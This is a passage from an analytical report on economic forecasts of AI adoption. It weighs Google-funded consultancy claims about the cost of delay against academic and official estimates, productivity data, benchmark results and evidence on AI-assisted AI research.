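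By November 2025 Google Cloud was using the figure to help sell cloud computing. Its *Europe Must Accelerate Cloud Investment to Unlock EUR1.2 Trillion in AI-Driven Growth* (2025) asks policymakers to create the best conditions for investing in AI and cloud infrastructure. Google is one of the three American companies that dominate Europe's cloud market.

Google also paid for national versions. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, reported that the Irish one predicted a gain of €40–45 billion a year, falling to €8–10 billion if adoption was delayed by five years. The Irish Times' *Generative AI could boost Irish GDP by €45bn, Google-commissioned report claims* (2024) put the top of the range in its headline but also disclosed that Google had paid for the report. In Luxembourg, Delano, a local news site, reported a predicted gain of €6–8 billion a year and a plea to the government not to delay.

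Jackson (2024), in *Google*, a story for the site TechRepublic, also misreported the 8% as "8% of growth a year". An economy that grew by 8% a year would more than double in ten years, whereas the consultants expect AI to add at most 1.4% in any single year.

The predicted date of the gain has also moved later. Implement Consulting Group's *The economic opportunity of AI in Italy* (2024) counts from 2023, the first full year of generative AI, so the 8% should arrive around 2033. Jackson's article gave 2034. In October 2025 the consultants still told ministers that the gain would come "in ten years", which would now mean 2035. The same report gives the 12 countries a combined gain of €500 billion, slightly more than the sum of its highest estimates for the individual countries, whose ranges add up to €436–499 billion.

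### What a five-year delay would cost

A reader can rebuild the curve from what the consultants published. If half of the eventual gain has arrived by year 10, when the gain is 8%, the full gain is 16% of GDP. An S-curve with that ceiling is

gain in year t = 16 ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − 10))),

where k sets how steep it is. The delayed country is following the same path five years behind, so its 2% in year 10 is what a punctual country has in year 5. That requires k = ln 7 ÷ 5, or about 0.39.

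This curve is steepest in year 10, when it rises by 1.56 points of GDP in a year. GDP is by then 8% higher, so that is growth of about 1.4%, which matches the consultants' published peak growth rate.

| Year | Gain if on time (% of GDP) | Gain if five years late | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| 15 | 14.0 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| 20 | 15.7 | 14.0 | 1.7 |
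| 25 | 16.0 | 15.7 | 0.3 |

The headline gap of 6 points (8% versus 2%) is close to the widest gap, which is about 7 points and occurs halfway between years 10 and 15. The late-adopting country then catches up almost completely by year 25.

Moving an S-curve to the right by five years removes an area equal to five times its ceiling. With a ceiling of 16% of GDP, the total loss is 80% of one year's GDP, spread over about 25 years. For the EU, that is €12–14 trillion. At the 3.5% annual discount rate British officials usually use, the loss would have a present value of a little over half of one year's GDP.

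The size of the loss depends heavily on where the gain levels off. If it levelled off at 9%, soon after year 10, the loss would be 45% of a year's GDP, and the gap would shrink to one percentage point by year 15. But growth would peak around year 7, which doesn't fit the consultants' description.

The loss would be very large even if it were temporary. On the main curve, each year of delay costs 16% of a year's GDP, and even one month costs more than 1%. If the consultants are right about the payoff, a government would have good reason to remove obstacles quickly even if latecomers can recover.

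The consultants recommend clearer regulation, copyright rules that support innovation, more computing capacity and more training, but they don't estimate how much time any of these would save. Google would benefit directly from several of them. The five-year delay is an assumption to illustrate the cost, not a prediction of what would happen if the EU ignored the advice. In their main scenario, the consultants expect the EU's richer countries to be only two or three years behind the United States.

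The assumption that latecomers progress at the same speed as early adopters may also be too pessimistic, because a firm that starts in 2030 will probably buy better and cheaper AI than one that started in 2025.

### What would make the loss permanent?

The curve above does not imply that the loss is permanent. Implement Consulting Group's *The economic opportunity of generative AI in Hungary* (2024) forecasts a gain of 5% there in about ten years, rather than 8%, and the EU study forecasts slower adoption in Central and Eastern Europe. On the curve, a lag of about two years would account for the difference, although Hungary's mix of jobs may also contribute. In either case, Hungary keeps gaining after the tenth year.

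The consultants make one claim that would imply a permanent loss. On a page about policy, they write that successful adoption brings not just higher productivity but a "permanently higher growth rate". If that were true, delay would cause a permanent loss even without a first-mover advantage. Suppose AI raises growth by half a percentage point a year for ever. A country that starts five years late would remain about 2.5% poorer than the others, even though it later grows just as fast. But the claim contradicts the S-curve, where the extra growth peaks in year 10 and then fades to nothing. To support the claim, they would have to show that AI keeps speeding up research and invention, and that other countries can't simply use the results.

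A country could also lose permanently by handling adoption badly. In another scenario, the EU adopts AI on time but fails to move displaced workers into productive jobs or to use the time AI frees up well. The gain in year 10 is 5% instead of 8%. If this three-eighths shortfall never closed, a country would lose 6% of GDP every year once adoption was complete. By about year 23, its total loss would exceed that of a country that adopted five years late but managed the change well. On the consultants' figures, then, retraining matters at least as much as speed in the long run.

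The comparison with America is less dramatic than the warnings suggest. The consultants expect the American economy's lead over the EU's to grow from 16% in 2023 to 23% in 2034, with AI adding 9% to the American economy and 8% to the EU's. The difference in AI gains explains only about one point of that seven-point increase, and the consultants attribute the rest mainly to a shrinking European workforce. A five-year delay in the EU would raise the American lead to about 30% (1.23 × 1.08 ÷ 1.02), after which the EU would start to recover the difference.

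### How large is the gain in the first place?

The loss from adopting AI late is proportional to the gain from adopting it, and economists' estimates of that gain differ by more than a factor of ten. The British government's estimate is near the top of that range. When it announced its AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025, the government said that AI could be worth up to £47 billion a year on average over a decade. It also gave an estimate, which it attributed to the International Monetary Fund (IMF), that fully embracing AI could raise productivity growth by as much as 1.5 percentage points a year.

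The £47 billion is 1.5% of about £3.1 trillion, a plausible average for British GDP over the decade, so officials probably got it by multiplying the two. But extra growth compounds, so after ten years at an extra 1.5 points a year, GDP would be 16% higher than otherwise, or nearly £500 billion a year. The £47 billion only makes sense as the amount AI adds each year on top of its earlier gains. Reading it as the whole annual benefit would understate the claim by a factor of ten at the end of the decade. Both figures are qualified by "as much as", so they are estimates of potential gains.

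At the other end is the economist Daron Acemoglu, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He multiplied three numbers:

19.9% of tasks exposed to AI × 23% of those worth automating within ten years × 14.4% average cost saving ≈ 0.66%.

That figure is the rise in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital together) over the whole decade. Allowing for some extra investment, he expected GDP to be about 1% higher.

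Acemoglu's figure is probably too low. He took the 23% from research on computer vision and applied it to all kinds of AI, and he took the cost saving from early experiments with chatbots. Both are likely to be higher with today's systems. He also left out new products and faster scientific discovery. If firms automated 80% of the exposed tasks, the gain would be 2.3%, and if the cost saving doubled as well, it would be 4.6%. Even so, it takes large changes to reach the numbers in the Google study.

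Official economists' estimates mostly fall in between. OECD researchers estimated in 2024 that AI could add 0.4–0.9 points a year to labour productivity growth, or 4–9% over a decade. IMF economists forecast in 2025 that AI would raise European productivity by only about 1% over five years, compared with 2% on the Google study's curve. NITI Aayog, India's government think tank, now expects AI to add $500–600 billion by 2035, less than the $957 billion it had quoted from Accenture, though the two figures may not measure quite the same thing.

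The next table shows how the cost of a five-year delay changes if each gain follows the same S-curve, with half of it arriving in the first ten years:

| Estimate | Gain after ten years (% of GDP) | Cost of a five-year delay (% of one year's GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 1 | 10 |
| OECD researchers | 4–9 | 40–90 |
| Implement Consulting Group | 8 | 80 |
| British government, using the IMF's upper figure | 16 | 160 |

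Another consultancy modelled fast and slow adoption directly. KPMG's *Generative AI and Economic Growth* (2025) puts the gain to the world economy by 2050 at $11.04 trillion if adoption is rapid and $9.83 trillion if it is slow. Slow adoption still delivers 89% of the gain. KPMG sells advice on AI and has an incentive to stress urgency, so the small gap is useful evidence. But the comparison is between global scenarios, not between early and late countries, so it can't show whether early adopters would keep an advantage.

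Adding up several of these estimates would count some gains twice. Implement Consulting Group's *The European AI innovation opportunity* (2025) repeats the 8% and presents a further €450 billion from using AI to speed up innovation. The original study's "more powerful" scenario, which raises the gain to 10%, already assumed more innovation, so it may already include at least part of the €450 billion.

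### What would test these claims, and when?

Several of the warnings are too vague to fail. Osborne didn't specify which countries would fall behind, by how much or how long "difficult to reverse" means. A supporter could turn each warning into a forecast by naming a measure and a date:

| Claim | What would support a permanent loss | When it can be checked |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: falling behind will be hard to reverse | Countries that used AI heavily in 2026 grow faster than others with similar incomes, and those that adopt later don't close the gap | A first look around 2031; the catch-up not before the late 2030s |
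| Tony Blair Institute: gaps compound | The gap keeps widening after late countries reach the same level of use | Past technologies can be checked now; AI in the late 2030s |
| Kendall: waiting is not rewarded | Countries that led at the end of her 24 months are still ahead years after others have adopted | Use after 24 months; income at least a decade later |
| Implement Consulting Group: 8% or 2% | Late countries level off below 16%, or growth stays higher for good | 2% due in 2028, 8% in 2033, catch-up by about 2048 |
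| British government: £47 billion a year | None, since this is a payoff claim with no late country in it | 2035 |

The earliest date is 2028, but a gain of 2% over five years adds only 0.4 points a year to growth, which a recession or an energy crisis could easily hide. AI use is easier to check, because Eurostat surveys firms every year and the consultants expect about half of all adoption by the mid-2030s. If use were far below their forecast by 2030, the payoff would very probably be late as well.

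Comparing countries would be a stronger test than following one. Researchers could ask whether EU members whose firms adopted AI by 2025 grew faster over the next ten years than members with similar incomes whose firms adopted later. They would also need a placebo test like Ford's, since the early adopters may already have been growing faster before 2023. A lead that appeared in 2033 and had almost disappeared by 2048 would confirm the Google study and refute the claim that the loss is irreversible, but governments will have to make most of their decisions about AI before 2033.

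## How far does the past record apply to AI?

Governments deciding about AI before 2033 have to judge it partly by earlier technologies, but the comparison may be unfair. Mobile operators mostly sold the 5G that engineers had specified before the launch, and often a basic version of it. AI systems, by contrast, have improved a great deal within a single year, and AI companies now use them to help build the next ones. But firms have so far gained much less from AI than its test results would suggest, just as American factories were slow to benefit from electricity in its first decades.

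### What changed between 2025 and 2026

The Remote Labor Index is a good measure of whether AI can do work that people pay for. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects, mostly ones freelancers had already finished, in fields such as game development, architecture and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The researchers gave AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) the same brief and files, and trained evaluators compared the results with the freelancer's work. An agent succeeded only if its work met the brief as well as the freelancer's and a reasonable client would have accepted it.

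In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or about six of them. About a year later a new model succeeded on 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, and the three other models scored in that comparison succeeded on between 18% and 21%. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required physical labour, contact with other people or a long wait for results.

A 41% success rate doesn't cut a client's costs by 41%, since somebody has to check the work. Take an invented client who would pay a freelancer $200. An AI attempt costs $20 and checking it costs $50. If the client tries AI first and hires the freelancer when it fails, the expected cost is

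20 + 50 + (1 − p) × 200,

where p is the AI's success rate. At 2.5% this comes to $265, so the client is better off ignoring AI. At 41.3% it is $187, a saving of about 6%, and at 80% it is $110. The break-even point is 35%. In this example AI could improve for years without saving the client anything and then start to pay off quickly, so a flat result early on is weak evidence that the payoff will never come.

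Progress on tests of ability has also accelerated. The best score on an index that pools many tests grew almost twice as fast in the two years to about the end of 2025 as in the two years before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* says the speed-up may not extend to tasks whose results are hard to verify. Companies train recent models partly by rewarding correct answers, which is easier in mathematics and programming than in work such as managing a hospital.

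AI use is also spreading quickly. The European Commission's *2026 State of the Digital Decade package* (2026) reports that nearly 20% of EU enterprises use AI, after a rise of 48% in 2025. The share was about 8% in 2023. Cloud computing reached about 20% in 2014, eight years after Amazon began renting out servers.

Eurostat counts a firm as a user even if AI does only one small job for it, though. On the adoption curve behind the "8% or 2%" warning, only about 4% of all eventual adoption would have happened by 2025. That figure and Eurostat's can both be right if many firms use AI a little. American evidence fits this reading. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that use is growing rapidly but that most firms don't use AI very intensively, or at all.

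### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Earlier technologies also helped engineers build their successors, as computers did when chip designers began to use them. Some people worry, or hope, that AI could do most of this work itself. If it did, each generation would arrive sooner than the last, and forecasts based on past technologies would be far too low.

The main finding of a section of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, is that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, though AI is automating some components of the research while humans remain involved. According to figures from the report in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), AI writes more than 75% of the lab's production code, and the share of code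 changes in which AI did most of the work rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September. People still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of the changes.

On 29 November DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (AI that helps to build better AI) a major factor in the lab's recent gains. He didn't attribute all the gains to it, and said that nothing had changed overnight and that Google had chosen the right investments six or seven months earlier (Morris, 2026, *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها*, the Arabic version of the Financial Times interview).

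Both statements could be true. As the remaining problems get harder, AI may do much of the work that keeps progress on its usual trend without pushing it above that trend. Google also had different incentives in each statement. In October, its parent company lost half a trillion dollars of market value in a single day because of its plan to spend $205 billion on AI, so executives had reason to stress what the money was buying. In a safety report, finding rapid acceleration would probably oblige Google to add safeguards. The report is still the better evidence because its staff set out to measure the effect, but it covers only the first of the four Gemini 4 models.

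Other companies describe a similar division of labour. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of Anthropic's code, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The company distinguishes between carrying out a task someone else has specified, designing an approach to a given goal, and deciding which problems are worth working on. An AI would need to do all three to design its own successor.

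The Next Web's *A DeepMind exec finally said what the trillion-dollar AI spend is for* reports that Jasjeet Sekhon, DeepMind's chief strategy officer, described the industry's spending as a bet on AI self-improvement and conceded that current revenue can't justify the cost. The spending therefore shows how confident these companies are, but it isn't evidence of a payoff. Telecoms operators and Australian stockbrokers also spent heavily on technologies that disappointed them.

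### Much more code, a little more software

Programmers took up generative AI early and use it heavily, so a large payoff should appear in software before most other industries. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website where programmers store and share code. They used records from Microsoft, which owns GitHub, to date each developer's first use of three kinds of AI tool: one that completes lines of code, one that works alongside the developer, and one that works alone on an assigned task.

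They matched each new user with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had the tools. They also ran a placebo test, as Ford did for 5G, by applying the same method to coding tools that don't use AI. The table shows the level of each activity after a developer has adopted all three kinds of tool, where 1 is the level before adoption.

| Stage of the work | Level after adoption |
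|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 |

Commits therefore rose by 180% and releases by 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by the steps that people still do, such as reviewing code and deciding what to release. They estimate how easily more AI output can replace human effort at each step. Economists call this the elasticity of substitution, and here it is 0.25, which is low. If both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight (an assumption made here to keep the arithmetic simple), output at one step is

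Y = (½ × AI output⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3).

If human effort stays at 1, Y is 1.24 when AI output rises to 2.8, and only 1.26 when AI output rises without limit. Better AI at the first step would add almost nothing, but AI that could also do the reviewing would remove the limit on Y.

Customers' measurable gains have been even smaller. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores, since mid-2025, but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. The study leaves out software that companies write for themselves, where much of the benefit may be.

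The trend supports the optimists slightly more than the totals do. Tools that complete lines of code raised software releases by only 10%, while agents that work alongside the developer raised them by 20%. The newest agents may raise them by more. But software suits AI unusually well because a computer can test code by running it, so other industries will probably progress more slowly.

### Productivity figures and early adopters

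Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, in American businesses outside farming was 2.4% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. According to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), it grew during the quarter at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest since 2020. Quarterly figures are unreliable, and a month earlier the bureau had estimated that rate at 3.6%. Manufacturing productivity fell by 0.1% over the year.

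Since the end of 2019, productivity has grown by 2.3% a year, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019. This is weak evidence of an effect from AI, because about half of the period since 2019 came before ChatGPT and the long-run average is 2.2%. Carollo and colleagues think that the recent improvement probably has causes older than generative AI, and that AI's effect on overall productivity has been small so far. They did most of their analysis by June 2026, before the strong third quarter.

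These figures can't rule out the optimistic forecasts either. On the curve in the Google-funded study, AI should add only about 0.3 percentage points to growth in 2026, much less than the size of the bureau's revisions. The industries that use AI most are a better place to look for an effect. Productivity in the information sector, which includes software, publishing and telecoms, has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived, according to the FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). That sector produces about a twentieth of American output, so an extra 5 percentage points of growth there would raise the national figure by only about a quarter of a point.

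The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) reports that company executives are increasingly likely to mention AI when they tell investors about productivity, though investors want to hear this. Executives were less enthusiastic in *Firm Data on AI* (2026), for which the economist Ivan Yotzov and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 of them in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than 80% reported that AI had no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, near the low end of the OECD's estimates.

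Studies that compare adopters with non-adopters give mixed results. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers to official pay records. Two years after ChatGPT appeared, users reported saving about 3% of their working time, but the researchers could rule out an average effect on pay or hours larger than 1%. A 2026 study of about 12,000 European firms, by economists at the Bank for International Settlements and the European Investment Bank, found that AI raised labour productivity by about 4%. They predicted each firm's use of AI from the behaviour of similar American firms, to reduce the bias from good firms adopting first. Their survey also counted big-data analysis as AI, so the 4% does not measure the effect of generative AI alone.

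Sound comparisons between countries that adopted generative AI early and those that adopted it late are hard to find, and three or four years would be too short to show whether the late adopters catch up.

### Have forecasters underestimated AI?

One way to reconcile the two sides is to say that experts underestimate what AI will be able to do and overestimate how much money it will make. The section on the strategies of 2016 to 2019 supports the second half so far. For the first half, there are several forecasts with dates that have passed:

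| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2016: AI matches the best entrants in the Putnam, a hard university mathematics contest | About 2050 | 2025 |
| AI researchers, 2016: a robot folds laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | About 2022 | Not by 2022 |
| Paid forecasters, 2021: best score on MATH, a test of school competition problems, by June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
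| Forecasting tournament, 2022: AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% chance (people with strong forecasting records), 8.6% (experts) | July 2025 |
| Online survey, around the end of 2024: yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI by the end of 2025 | About $16 billion | About $30 billion |

The 2021 forecasts of AI performance in mathematics were much too low. Jacob Steinhardt, the Berkeley statistician who commissioned them, noted that the forecasters had considered a score like the actual 50.3% extremely unlikely. AI researchers have also moved their own estimates earlier. In a 2022 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, their median estimate of when machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task was 2060, and a year later it was 2047.

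The laundry forecast was too optimistic, and so were many predictions about driverless cars. In the 1980s, DARPA's experts and the planners of Japan's Fifth Generation project overestimated what computers would be able to do by the early 1990s. So experts have underestimated AI mainly in language, mathematics and programming since about 2020. Some of that pattern also comes from how people choose tests. Researchers build benchmarks around tasks that look just out of reach, companies then train their models for them, and skills that stay out of reach for decades get less attention.

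The other half of the rule has exceptions too. The survey forecast of AI companies' revenue was far too low. Revenue isn't the same as a gain to the economy, but the forecast was still an economic one, and the customers chose to pay. The large forecasts for generative AI also cover periods that won't end for years.

Separating what AI can do from how widely it is adopted still helps show where forecasts go wrong. AI learned to write essays and computer programs sooner than most people expected in 2017, but the gains that PwC, Accenture and McKinsey forecast haven't appeared on schedule, so the error is probably in their assumptions about adoption. For example, in 2016 Geoffrey Hinton advised against training more radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. AI did become good at reading many kinds of scan, but hospitals kept hiring radiologists, who also talk to patients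 and doctors, perform procedures and take legal responsibility for the result.

### Can a country that only uses AI gain a lasting lead?

Companies that build AI have several possible sources of a lasting lead, but few of them carry over to countries that use it.

Firms that use AI learn which jobs to give it and how to check the results. Some of this knowledge goes out of date quickly. The AI tools that programmers used in 2022 completed lines of code, while those of 2025 could take on a whole task. Existing skills may matter more than an early start. A study in Science of more than 30 million code contributions found that less experienced programmers used AI most but that the productivity gains went to experienced ones, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*. A country with many good programmers could therefore start late and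 still benefit quickly.

The same researchers estimated that by the end of 2024, programmers in the United States wrote around a third of their new functions with AI, compared with about 12% in China. China still became a leader in openly released models the following year, so early use at home was evidently not necessary for that.

Data generated by using AI often goes to the supplier, which can use it to improve its products for every customer. A hospital or factory owns its records, which can become more valuable when AI can analyse them. But if it adopts AI five years later, it will still have those records, provided it has kept them in good order.

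Computing power is a stronger reason to move early. Carollo and colleagues report that spending on data centres has climbed sharply and that memory chips and other inputs have become more expensive. If computing stays scarce, countries that reserved capacity early through long contracts could have access that others lack, at least for some years, even if their firms were slow to use it. The EU has only 9% of the world semiconductor market, against its 2030 target of 20%.

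Talent splits in a similar way. The few thousand researchers who can build leading models work at a handful of companies, mostly American and Chinese. A country adopting AI depends more on the ordinary engineers in Ding's argument, who take years to train. Computing specialists make up 5% of EU employment, half the European Commission's 2030 target. This shortage could slow Europe down for a decade, but countries with early AI strategies have it too.

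Dependence on foreign suppliers can turn early adoption into a disadvantage. A firm that has reorganised its work around one company's model may later face a higher price or lose access. In 2024 OpenAI blocked users in China from the service that lets developers build on its models. The European Commission says the EU still depends significantly on non-EU providers for cloud services and cybersecurity, and AI usually runs on those clouds.

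Competition among suppliers reduces this risk. Morris recalls that in August 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis declared Gemini finished and DeepMind no longer a leading lab. By November, Google's models were back at the top of the rankings. When the lead changes this quickly, customers can bargain and switch. But Google had spent a decade building its own chips and data centres, so a country starting from nothing couldn't repeat its recovery.

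AI that improves itself could make a builder's lead grow instead of shrink. The gains would then go first to the countries where the builders are. Britain or India could buy whatever the builders chose to sell, but using today's chatbots two years before their neighbours wouldn't give them a share of that lead. For these countries, the case for building AI, or securing access to it, is separate from the case for adopting it quickly.

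### When is it worth waiting?

Waiting has value when a technology improves fast, because a later buyer gets a better version for less money. Suppose a firm needs £100,000 of AI software and computing, and £900,000 of training and reorganisation. In a year, the software and computing cost 90% less, in line with the tenfold yearly fall in the cost of using AI that Britain's technology secretary described, while the other costs stay the same. With a discount rate of 3.5%, waiting a year cuts the total cost in today's money from £1 million to (10,000 + 900,000) ÷ 1.035, or about £879,000. The firm should start now if it expects a first-year benefit greater than the roughly £121,000 it would save by waiting.

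The answer changes if new tools make the preparation obsolete. If the firm that starts now has to redo half of its training and reorganisation a year later, the cost of starting now rises to about £1.43 million in today's money, and the first-year benefit would have to exceed about £556,000 to justify starting now. So the falling price of AI matters less in this example than how long the reorganisation stays useful. Tidy records and staff who understand the work will probably stay useful, but detailed instructions for one particular model probably won't.

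The cost of waiting also rises as AI gets better. For the client in the freelancing example, waiting cost nothing at a success rate of 2.5% and about $13 a project at 41.3%, and it would cost $90 at 80%. National estimates of the cost of delay count the lost benefits but leave out what latecomers save on prices and mistakes. That omission makes them overstate the loss, but they could also understate it if early use leads to new products forecasters haven't thought of.

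A firm learns from waiting only if others adopt first and publish what happened. It can learn sooner from a small trial if it measures its costs beforehand, which most British government departments didn't do before they went online.

### Which past cases resemble AI?

Reference-class forecasting gives a wide range of answers for AI. The table corrects the forecast that AI will add 8% to the EU's GDP in ten years by the results of five past forecasts:

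| Past forecast of benefits | Share that came about | The 8% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| GOV.UK Verify | 25%, by its managers' own doubtful count | 2.0% |
| EU cloud strategy | 47%, by a later estimate | 3.8% |
| Passengers on new railways | 66% | 5.3% |
| Public construction projects of all kinds | 94% | 7.5% |
| American 4G | More than 100%, by an industry estimate | More than 8% |

Only the table's two rows on construction use data from more than one programme, and railways have little in common with AI. The table can show that a cut is plausible, but not how large it should be.

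Comparing AI with different past technologies for different claims is more defensible than looking for one that resembles it in every way. In its use, AI is more like broadband and cloud computing than blockchain or Verify, because millions of people already pay for it and don't have to wait for others to join. Electricity and computers are closer comparisons for its payoff, since their gains came slowly, and the results for software releases fit that pattern. Cloud computing is the nearest precedent for a lead among countries that use AI, since European firms benefited from American services.

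None of these classes contains a technology that could take over most of the research needed to improve it. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that AI will resemble earlier general-purpose technologies and add 4% to GDP in ten years, and a 20% chance that it will speed up its own development and add 30%. All of these numbers are invented. The average forecast is

0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 30 = 9.2%,

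and about two-thirds of it comes from the case with no precedent. If the chance of that case is 5% instead, the average falls to 5.3%. Past technology strategies are a reasonable guide to the 4%, but they contain almost no information about whether the other probability should be 20% or 5%. Measurements like Google's, of how much AI speeds up AI research, are much better evidence on that.
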